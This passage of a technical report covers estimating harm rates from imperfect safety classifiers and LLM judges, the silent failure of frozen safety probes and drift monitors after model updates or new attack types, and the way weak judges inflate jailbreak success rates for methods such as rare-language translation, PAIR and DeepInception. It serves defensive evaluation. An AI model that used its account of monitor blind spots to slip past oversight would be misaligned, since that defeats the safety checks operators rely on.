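| Rogan–Gladen | sensitivity and specificity | 5% |

PPI++ with its best weight also gives 19%, because for yes-or-no verdicts and a very large set of outputs it reduces to conditional calibration.

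If the classifier's error rates carry over to the new data, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate is right, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common harm is. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that kept the true rate at 50% in the new data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while PPI, conditional calibration and the labels alone became biased.

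They argue that stable error rates are a realistic assumption, since the same judge processes both datasets with the same prompt. They concede that length or style might affect a judge differently in each dataset. In that case, one could measure the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers, correct each group, and combine the results.

HarmBench picked these answers partly by the classifier's verdict, which is a further reason for doubt. Selecting this way can distort sensitivity and specificity without changing the share of harmful items among those flagged or among those unflagged. If those shares also hold for the new outputs, the true rate is 19% and the Rogan–Gladen estimate is badly wrong. The existing numbers can't show whether the shares hold, but labels on the new outputs could.

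### Which method gives the narrowest interval

In January 2026, Chen, Lu and colleagues responded to an early version of the paper by Lee and colleagues with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They assume that people label a random sample of the outputs in question, and prove that PPI then has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that is better than chance.

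They also derive an efficient estimator, meaning that no well-behaved method has lower variance in large samples. It replaces each verdict with the share of harmful items among labelled items that got the same verdict, averages these shares over all outputs, and adds a correction from the labels. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best weight is equally precise. For ratings on a scale, the efficient estimator can be more precise because it estimates the share of harmful items at each rating separately.

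The differences are large when harm is rare. Applying the variance formulas to the HarmBench classifier's error rates, with 596 labels drawn at random from a very large set of outputs, gives these 95% margins in percentage points:

| True rate of harm | Labels alone | PPI | PPI++ | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | ±4.0 | ±2.5 | ±2.3 | ±2.9 |
| 20% | ±3.2 | ±2.8 | ±2.3 | ±3.3 |
| 5% | ±1.7 | ±2.9 | ±1.6 | ±3.5 |
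| 1% | ±0.8 | ±2.9 | ±0.8 | ±3.6 |

When the true rate of harm is 45%, every method beats using the labels alone. At 5%, PPI and Rogan–Gladen do much worse than the labels alone, and PPI++ does only slightly better.

Weaker judges widen the gap. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They then tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The task was to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and 10% of the votes served as labels. The 90% intervals had these average widths, on a scale where 1 covers every possible win rate:

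| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they covered nearly every possible value. The judges in this test were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels. By the textbook formula, that many labels alone would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have contributed little or nothing even to the best methods.

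The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues accept that Rogan–Gladen can have a higher variance, and Chen and colleagues leave changes in prevalence to future work. The plain-language summary of the conference version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* calls the approach based on human labels "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget. PPI++ is the better choice for a team that can label a random sample of its own outputs. Rogan–Gladen is for a team whose only labelled set is older and has a different share of harm, provided there is good reason to believe that the error rates still apply.

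### When automated verdicts are worth having

A labelled sample is necessary for any of these corrections, so a company could also just use the labels to estimate the rate of harm and drop the detector. Lee and colleagues calculated when the Rogan–Gladen estimate has the lower variance for the same number of labels, assuming that judging extra outputs costs nothing. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be higher than about 0.854. Even then, the estimate is better only over a certain range of true rates:

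| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which Rogan–Gladen beats labels alone |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | none |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

When harm is rare, a classifier improves on labels alone roughly when its false-positive rate is lower than the prevalence. The HarmBench classifier, which has a 16% false-positive rate, does so only if between about 21% and 95% of outputs are harmful. At a true rate of 5%, a company that labelled 596 of its own outputs and found 30 harmful would have a Wilson interval from 3.5% to 7.1%. That is less than half as wide as the interval from the classifier and the HarmBench labels.

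Lee and colleagues also checked seven current LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, and none qualified at any true rate, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers, so whether a judge qualifies depends partly on the task. Better judges may not help much on Chatbot Arena, because voters differ in taste, so no judge can predict every vote. A judge that applies a clear rule about harm could do better.

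The limit of 0.854 applies to Rogan–Gladen and not to PPI++, which can give a weak judge a small weight. With PPI++ and plenty of judged outputs, the variance is that of the labels alone multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels:

ρ² = J² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (reported rate × (1 − reported rate))

For the HarmBench classifier, ρ² is about 0.66 at a true rate of 45%, so 596 labels combined with the classifier's verdicts give an estimate as precise as about 1,750 labels alone. The equivalent is about 740 labels at a true rate of 5% and 599 at 0.1%. A better detector would help more. One with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would cut the variance by 42% at a true rate of 1%.

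This comparison counts every label as a new cost. Existing labels, such as those from HarmBench, are free to reuse, and a rough estimate from them may be good enough to decide whether to pay for new ones.

### Dividing the labels between harmful and harmless items

Random samples of outputs contain whatever mix of harm they happen to contain. Rogan–Gladen, by contrast, needs only a sensitivity and a specificity, so a team can choose how many items of each class to label. Lee and colleagues derive the split that gives the shortest interval when both error rates are low. In this report's terms, it is

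harmless labels / harmful labels ≈ (1/reported rate − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate)

The class that is more common and more often misclassified should get more labels. For the HarmBench classifier and a reported rate of 20%, the formula gives about ten harmless items for each harmful one. Using 541 harmless and 55 harmful labels instead of 326 and 270 would reduce the margin in the example from 4.7 points to 3.7.

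The formula uses the reported rate in place of the true one, which is a poor approximation when most flags are false alarms. With the corrected rate of 5%, the best split is about 44 to 1, or 583 harmless labels and 13 harmful ones. The margin would then be 3.6 points, hardly better than before. Thirteen items are also too few to reveal a serious problem with sensitivity, so the less extreme split is safer.

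Because the error rates are unknown, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first, for example ten items of each class. The team uses the pilot to calculate how to split the labels between the classes, then labels the remaining items to match, keeping at least the pilot number in each class. In their simulations with 200 labels, this gave shorter intervals than an even split. But ten items give only a crude estimate of an error rate. A team also seldom knows whether an item is harmful before labelling it, so the method suits harmless and harmful sets from separate sources better than live traffic.

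A detector with more than two labels needs even more labelled items. Correcting Qwen3Guard's "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" counts would require measuring how often items of each true class get each verdict, arranging the shares in a matrix, and inverting it. Lee and colleagues simulated this for six grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", with a judge that favoured the middle grades. Of 1,000 items, 250 were truly "weak accept". The raw count averaged 312 and the corrected count 265, but the corrected count varied much more between runs. They suggest merging rarely used categories before applying the correction.

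### Fitting the rate and the error rates together

The Rogan–Gladen method estimates the classifier's error rates first, then treats them as fixed when calculating the rate of harm. Maximum likelihood instead estimates the rate of harm, sensitivity and false-positive rate together, using the values that make all the data most probable, including the flags on unlabelled outputs. In large samples, it is as precise as PPI++.

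Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add limits to this search. From the labelled items, they calculate a range for each error rate that has a 75% chance of containing the true value, and they allow only solutions within both ranges. This keeps the search from settling on implausible error rates when labels are scarce.

The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, about as much as 10% more labels would. A second version divides the outputs into groups by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately. It reduced the error by more than 30% when the researchers estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, using few human labels and Llama 3.3 70B as judge.

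The limits introduce some bias. If a limit excludes the true error rate, the estimate stays wrong however much data the team collects. The assumed false-positive rate matters most when harm is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a small error in it shifts the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity. The method also uses the same labels to set the limits and to fit the rates, which worked well in the experiments, but the researchers' theory doesn't cover it.

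A regression can combine the verdicts of many judges. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs and then judged one another's feedback. The judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. J was therefore about 0.2 at most, so a Rogan–Gladen estimate from a single judge would be very uncertain.

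The researchers compared several ways of using all 14 judges to estimate how much of a model's feedback was valid. The largest error was 14.8 percentage points when the majority decided, and 2.8 points when any four judges could reject an item. A regression that estimated each judge's error rates from the human-labelled feedback of five models reduced the largest error to 1.2 points. Those labels took about 200 hours. Only six models had human-labelled feedback, so calibrating on five left only one for testing. That is weak evidence that the same correction would work for a new model.

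## When a calibrated detector stops being calibrated

A labelled sample measures a detector's errors on the traffic and software of one period. Later, harmful traffic can become more common, users can start writing different prompts, and engineers can replace the model that a probe reads. Each of these changes invalidates some measurements but leaves others usable.

### Three kinds of change

A detector can lose its calibration when harmful items become more or less common but look the same as before, which researchers call label shift. It can also lose calibration when harmful or harmless items start to look different, for example because a service has opened in a new country. The detector itself can also change, because its owner retrains it, rewrites its prompt or, if it is a probe, updates the model whose activations it reads.

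| Measurement | Prevalence changes | Inputs change | Detector changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, false-positive rate, AUROC | still right | may be wrong | may be wrong |
| Threshold for a fixed error rate | still right | may be wrong | may be wrong |
| Precision | wrong | may be wrong | may be wrong |
| Score as a probability of harm | wrong, but adjustable | may be wrong | may be wrong |
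| Human labels on stored items | still right | right, but for untypical items | still right |

A change in prevalence alone is the easiest to handle. The detector's old error rates still apply, so the Rogan–Gladen formula can convert the new reported rate into an estimate of how common harmful items now are. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) extends this to any number of classes. Separate conformal thresholds for harmful and harmless items also roughly keep their intended error rates under this kind of change, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds.

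A detector that tested well can fail when its inputs change. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that a standard linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, and a standard attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%.

The linear probe fails because it averages token scores over the whole prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 2, which is above the default threshold of zero. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same passage gives an average of −0.94, and the probe doesn't flag it. A design that takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens missed only 3% of the long attacks, without training on any long prompts. Testing on labelled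 short prompts, however many, would not have revealed the difference between these designs.

When only the detector changes, the old labels are still valid, so the owner can run the new version on the stored items and fill in a new two-by-two table with little work. The danger is that the owner may not think to do this, because they don't see the detector as having changed.

### Frozen probes after a model update

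A probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version of one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the probes. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method.

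The damage also depended on what the probe was trained to detect. Probes for personal information had a large drop in performance in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separate dangerous requests from ones that merely sound dangerous. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations but in a slightly different direction.

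Duan's criteria concern ranking, so they can't show whether a threshold still produces the false-positive rate its owner chose. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this directly in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates between publicly released models of up to 9 billion parameters and repeated two of these tests on a second dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

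Here are six of the results:

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
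| OLMo-2-7B, last step of chat training | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The multiple in the table is 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 splits of the data.) AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests, and none of the probes counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

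When false alarms rose, sensitivity rose too, so those probes caught more harm but also caused many more interruptions. The last row is more worrying because, after a routine version update, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, and the only outward sign would have been fewer complaints about false alarms.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first phase, which mostly replaced a base model, trained only to continue text, with its chat version. Few companies would make that switch while a probe was in use. The other nine tests mostly involved updates to chat models. The rate at least doubled in two of them and fell by more than half in one. In both tests where it doubled, the prompt format had also changed. The two phases also differed in how the models processed their input, so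 the type of update may not explain the difference in their results.

Stricter thresholds were more fragile. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests with a 1% target, compared with five with a 5% target.

Fine-tuning for safety can be particularly disruptive to calibration. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B for just 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety examples, and the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, raised the rate to at most 1.6 times its target. Each result comes from a single training run, but longer runs gave a similar contrast. Safety training may move harmless prompts towards the side of the activation space that the probe classifies as harmful.

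### Checking a threshold with stored prompts

An update that shifts or stretches all the scores together moves items across the threshold but leaves AUROC unchanged. Suppose the scores of harmless items are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of these items. If an update raises the mean to 0.8, the same threshold flags about 6%. If the update also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold flags about 10%.

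This simple account fits the data well. In the second phase, Shire and Kim registered their predictions before scoring any of the 63 combinations of update and layer. The new mean and standard deviation accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the combinations, and the new mean alone did so in 73%.

It also suggests a check that a probe's owner can run after every update:

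1. Keep the harmless prompts that set the threshold, not just their scores.
2. Run them through the updated model and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the new scores.
3. Estimate how the false-positive rate has changed:

estimated change = Q((T − new mean) / new standard deviation) / Q((T − old mean) / old standard deviation)

4. Raise an alarm if the result is 2 or more, or 0.5 or less.

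Here *T* is the threshold and Q(x) is the share of a standard bell curve above x. In the example, the estimated change is about 10.

The check needs no new labels, but someone must already have established that the stored prompts are harmless. Shire and Kim tested it on probes at many layers of the first-phase models, 156 combinations in all, and compared it with three alternatives. "Damaged" means that the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts had at least doubled or halved.

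| Check | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05, or fell below 0.70 | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated change in false-positive rate | 92% | 90% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Any change in the distribution of scores | 97% | 54% |

The general test for a changed distribution was too sensitive because scores can shift a lot without affecting the few highest ones. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula and is easier to explain.

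If the check finds a problem, the same prompts can be used to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim left the probe unchanged and set the threshold so that 1% of the stored prompts' new scores lay above it. In all nine first-phase tests, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

Correcting the threshold does not necessarily restore sensitivity. For the worst-affected Mistral probe, sensitivity was 40% before the update, 79% after it, and 35% after the threshold was corrected. On the second dataset, the corresponding figures were 71%, 89% and 63%. A stored dirty set can reveal such a loss, again without new labels.

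Duan proposed a less dependable repair, which maps the new model's activations back to the old model's using unlabelled prompts run through both. Judged by AUROC, it repaired every stale probe in Duan's test. But when Shire and Kim tried one version of it, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every test. Anyone who uses this repair still has to check the threshold afterwards.

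The other repair sets the threshold on live traffic so that it flags the same share of requests as before. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the model update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful requests made up most of the fixed share that could be flagged, so the threshold rose and sensitivity fell to between 21% and 32%.

### Reusing one correction for several models

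Even when a judge that grades models' answers stays the same, its inputs change because each new model writes differently. Lee and colleagues argued that a judge's error rates should carry over from one set of answers to another. If so, a laboratory could label one model's answers and correct the results for the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the error rates don't carry over.

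Suppose people have labelled answers from model B only, and a laboratory uses B's error rates to correct the reported rate of harm for model A. In this report's terms, the error in A's estimate is

error = [P × (A's sensitivity − B's sensitivity) + (1 − P) × (A's false-positive rate − B's false-positive rate)] / B's J

where *P* is the true rate of harm in A's answers, and "A's sensitivity" means the judge's sensitivity on those answers. More labels for B don't reduce this error, and a weak judge magnifies it.

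For example, suppose a judge with a J of 0.81 flags 16% of model B's harmless answers and 20% of model A's, perhaps because A often adds warnings. If 5% of each model's answers are harmful and the judge is equally sensitive to both models' harmful answers, the corrected rate is 5% for B and 9.7% for A. With a J of 0.4, A's corrected rate would be 14.5%.

In Fiedler's most striking case, two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. Two larger models then read the reasoning, with the final letter removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. According to the benchmark's answer key, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 percentage points for Gemma.

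These are the estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals for the corrected ones:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

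The shared correction made an inaccurate estimate worse and gave it a narrow confidence interval. Both judges rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers but less than 3% of Qwen's. With Mistral Large as judge, the error formula predicted an estimate of Gemma's accuracy about 45 points too low, and the actual estimate was 52 points too low.

Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were then too wide to be useful. With the same total number of labels as the shared correction, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

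Fiedler proposes reporting two diagnostics, each with an interval, before trusting any such comparison: the judge's J on each model's answers, and the difference between the two values of J. In biology, both gave clear warnings. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference was far from zero.

The diagnostics can also look fine when the corrected comparison is wrong. On mathematics questions the two models were practically tied, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero with both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded a tie. Fiedler therefore treats the diagnostics as warning signs, not as proof that a comparison is sound.

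Comparing J across models can also miss a difference in how readily a judge flags each model's outputs. For example, the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate can both be 4 points higher for one model. J is then the same for both models, but at a J of 0.81 the corrected rate is still 4.9 points too high. Comparing sensitivity and false-positive rate separately would catch this, and it requires no labels beyond those needed for J.

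Any of these comparisons requires labeled outputs from every model, so a laboratory must still do much of the labeling that a shared correction was meant to avoid. The correction reduces labeling only later, if the laboratory keeps using the same judge and models and the judge's error rates have proved similar across those models.

Grading exam answers differs from recognising harm, and a J of 0.09 is unusually poor. But the calibration of harm detectors also depends on who wrote the text. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-Guard's calibration error was several times larger for one chatbot's responses than for another's. Ranking models by corrected harm rates therefore requires at least a small labelled sample from each model.

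### Watching scores as they arrive

Labels usually arrive late or not at all, so companies want to detect changes from the scores alone. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a standard method for this, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, on a sliding window of recent scores.

The monitor stores a reference set of scores from a normal period. After each new prompt, it compares the last 100 scores with that reference. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each group at or below that score, then records the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the difference at that score is 0.3. To set the alarm level, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, took the largest difference in each, and used the 97th percentile of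 those values.

The main experiment had 800 runs with four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or harmful requests in Singlish. A run counted as a success if the alarm came after the switch and there was no alarm on a matching stream without a switch. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs, and every failure was a false alarm rather than a missed switch. With a window of 100, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the switch on average.

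The detection delay depended on the combination of classifier and change. A shift to paraphrased requests took 28 prompts to detect with DeBERTa, a small fine-tuned classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma. A shift to Singlish took 94 prompts to detect with Llama Guard. An alarm level that suits one classifier may be a poor choice for another.

These results come from an easy version of the problem. The stream went from entirely harmless to almost entirely harmful, so the monitor was mostly detecting a huge rise in prevalence. Leong states that the experiment measures changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. In simulations where only some of the new prompts were harmful, the harmful share had to reach about 20% for the monitor to detect it reliably. CUSUM, a method that keeps a running total of small excesses, could detect a share of 4% after about 930 prompts. A rise in harm from 0.1% to 1%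 of traffic would be serious for most companies, but it is well below anything in these tests.

False alarms are also a problem. Between 2% and 9.5% of the unchanged 500-prompt streams set off an alarm, depending on the classifier. A service with 100,000 prompts a day processes 200 such streams, so it would have very roughly 4 to 19 false alarms daily.

Mixed traffic makes this worse. Leong set an alarm level on harmless prompts from one dataset, then ran the monitor on a mixture that also included general conversations, programming questions and creative writing. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the level on a sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. This is the same mistake as setting a detector's threshold on curated prompts, and it has the same remedy. The true effect could be larger, because Leong left out the 62% of creative-writing prompts that the classifier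 had scored as unsafe.

CUSUM may not work at all on mixed traffic. Its false-alarm rate rose to 100% in one run but barely changed in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

### When reweighting a conformal threshold does nothing

After an alarm, a company might try to repair a conformal threshold without collecting new labels. If some kinds of prompt have become more common, it can give more weight to the old labelled items that resemble them and recalculate the threshold. This is sound in theory if the weights are accurate and each kind of prompt is still as likely to be harmful as before.

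To estimate the weights, Leong trained a simple classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones using the safety detector's internal representation of each. An old prompt that looks new gets a high weight. But each representation contains between 768 and 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred prompts, so the classifier could separate old from new perfectly. No old prompt looked new, so they all received the same minimum weight. The repair therefore had no effect, because equal weights are equivalent to no weights.

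This happened with three of the four detectors. For paraphrased harmful requests, the target was that the set of plausible labels should contain the true one 90% of the time:

| Detector | Before the change | After, unrepaired | After, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 40% | 79% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 18% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 92% | 19% | 20% |

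Effective sample size, the usual check on reweighted data, is misleading here. It drops when a few items carry most of the weight, but in the failed repairs it was 300 out of 300, which normally looks ideal.

Compressing the representations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights raised Llama Guard's coverage on a collection of known jailbreaks from 56% to 89%, and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 90%. With 128 numbers, both repairs failed again.

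The method's successes are more suspect than its failures, because all of Leong's old labelled items were harmless and all of the new ones were harmful, which breaks the assumption behind the method. Reweighting harmless items can't show how a detector scores harmful ones, so any recovery was partly luck.

### Replies that contain no verdict

A detector can also fail by producing scores that mean nothing. Leong asked 35 language models to rate the risk of prompts from 0 to 1 and allowed them 16 tokens for the answer, which is plenty for one number. In this first screen, 12 models seemed to rate every prompt at about 1.0, even the harmless ones. Leong first thought this was a side effect of their safety training.

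Reasoning models write hidden working before they reply, and that working counts towards the token limit. Several models used all 16 tokens on it and returned an empty reply, which Leong's program recorded as a score of 1.0. In a follow-up with 100 prompts, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid scores with a 16-token limit. With 500 tokens, they gave valid scores for at least 99 of the 100 and separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

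What the failure looks like depends on the default value. If an empty reply counts as unsafe, as it did here, the false-positive rate goes to 100%. If it counts as safe, sensitivity goes to zero, which looks to the company like a fall in harm.

Dropping the empty replies isn't safe either, because they are not a random selection. With o3, half of the simple harmless prompts got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but it took 117 tokens for half of the harmful prompts with an attack string attached to get one. The harmful prompts were also longer, so harm itself may not be the cause. At 80 tokens, nearly every harmless prompt would get a score, but only about 13% of the harmful ones would. If half the prompts in a set were harmful, dropping the empty replies would reduce that share to 12%.

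Parsing errors can also produce numbers that look like data. Two stored scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 5.0 and 1945.0. The simplest protection is to record "no valid verdict" as a separate outcome, retry those items with a higher limit, and track how often that outcome occurs.

### When to collect new labels

A company can watch for signs of many of these failures with little effort. It can track the share of items flagged, the distribution of scores and the share of replies without a verdict. It can also rerun its stored clean and dirty sets after every change to the detector or its underlying model. Duan recommends such a check after any fine-tuning, and Shire and Kim recommend one after every update.

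Some events call for new human labels whatever these measures show:

| Event | Why stored labels are not enough |
|---|---|
| The judge starts grading a new model | its error rates may differ on that model's answers |
| The service adds a language, product or much longer inputs | stored items don't include them |
| A new kind of harm or attack appears | the dirty set has no examples of it |
| The definition of harm changes | old labels answer the old question |
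| Flags or scores shift and no software has changed | the cause could be more harm or more false alarms |

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data in every situation without assuming something about what kind of change has occurred. The last row is an example of this. A method that is right when only prevalence changes can be wrong when the inputs change, and the unlabelled data may fit both explanations equally well.

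A detector's sensitivity can fall without any change in the distribution of its scores. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 90 of those with a false-positive rate of 1%. Then a new type of harmful request replaces 100 of the harmless ones, and the detector scores it exactly as it scores harmless requests, so it catches about 1 of the 100. Sensitivity drops from 90% to 46%, but the distribution of scores and the number of flags stay the same. Any test that uses only the scores therefore gives the same result before and after the change.

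A test that examines only the text might detect an unfamiliar topic, but it couldn't determine whether the topic was harmful. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* points out that more unlabelled data describes the inputs more exactly but still doesn't reveal which label belongs to which inputs.

Even with routine labelling, a problem like this takes a long time to find. The detector now misses about 109 harmful requests a day among roughly 99,000 unflagged ones, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would contain about one of them. Reading the requests that score just below the threshold wouldn't help much, because the new type scores no higher than ordinary traffic. The company is more likely to learn of the problem from a user's complaint or from published reports of a new attack. It can then collect examples and measure the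 detector's sensitivity on them.

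## How unchecked harm judges distort attack success rates and release decisions

Reports of new attacks usually include an attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that count as successful. Gao points out that an automated judge almost always decides which attempts succeeded, and that researchers rarely check the judge. The judge's errors can make an ineffective attack look highly effective or a dangerous model look fit for release.

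### From refusal phrases to graded answers

Early jailbreak studies searched each answer for stock refusal phrases and counted the attack as a success if they found none. This takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it can count a nonsense reply as a successful attack. Other researchers reused toxicity scorers and moderation filters, but Mu (2026) explains in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a harmful answer can be politely worded and an offensive one can be useless to an attacker. More recent studies mostly use LLM judges or classifiers trained for the task, such as HarmBench's.

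Refusal matching is still in use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) matches about 215,000 responses against a list of 30 phrases as its main measure and also reports an LLM judge's results.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of how misleading attack success rates can be. Yong, Menghini and Bach had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried it, most of the answers were empty or incoherent. One looked like the start of a bomb recipe, but the full text contained nothing an attacker could use.

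Their own judge, StrongREJECT, is a set of instructions for a language model. The model decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no useful content.

To compare judges, the researchers collected 1,361 answers to requests disguised with 17 jailbreak methods. Five people rated each answer, and their median rating, also rescaled from 0 to 1, was treated as the correct score. The last column below shows how closely each judge's ranking of the methods' effectiveness against GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

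| Judge | Average score minus human score | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Refusal matching exaggerated how well the jailbreak methods worked, and it also tended to rank them in the wrong order. A further experiment suggests why. The researchers applied 37 jailbreak methods to requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers nearly anything, so any drop in score had to come from worse answers. The methods that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores most, and they also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore gives its highest scores to methods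 that often make the answers much worse.

Some jailbreaks did work. When the researchers took the highest score among the 37 methods for each request, the average was at least 0.95 on all three models with safety training. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of 37 scores favors responses that the judge mistakenly scored too high.

### One attack, three success rates

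Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 requests each time. They scored the answers by refusal matching, with a trained classifier, and with the language model Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. These are the average success rates for five of the attacks:

| Attack | Refusal matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT |
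|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Rewriting | 88% | 15% | 23% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62% | 7% | 53% |

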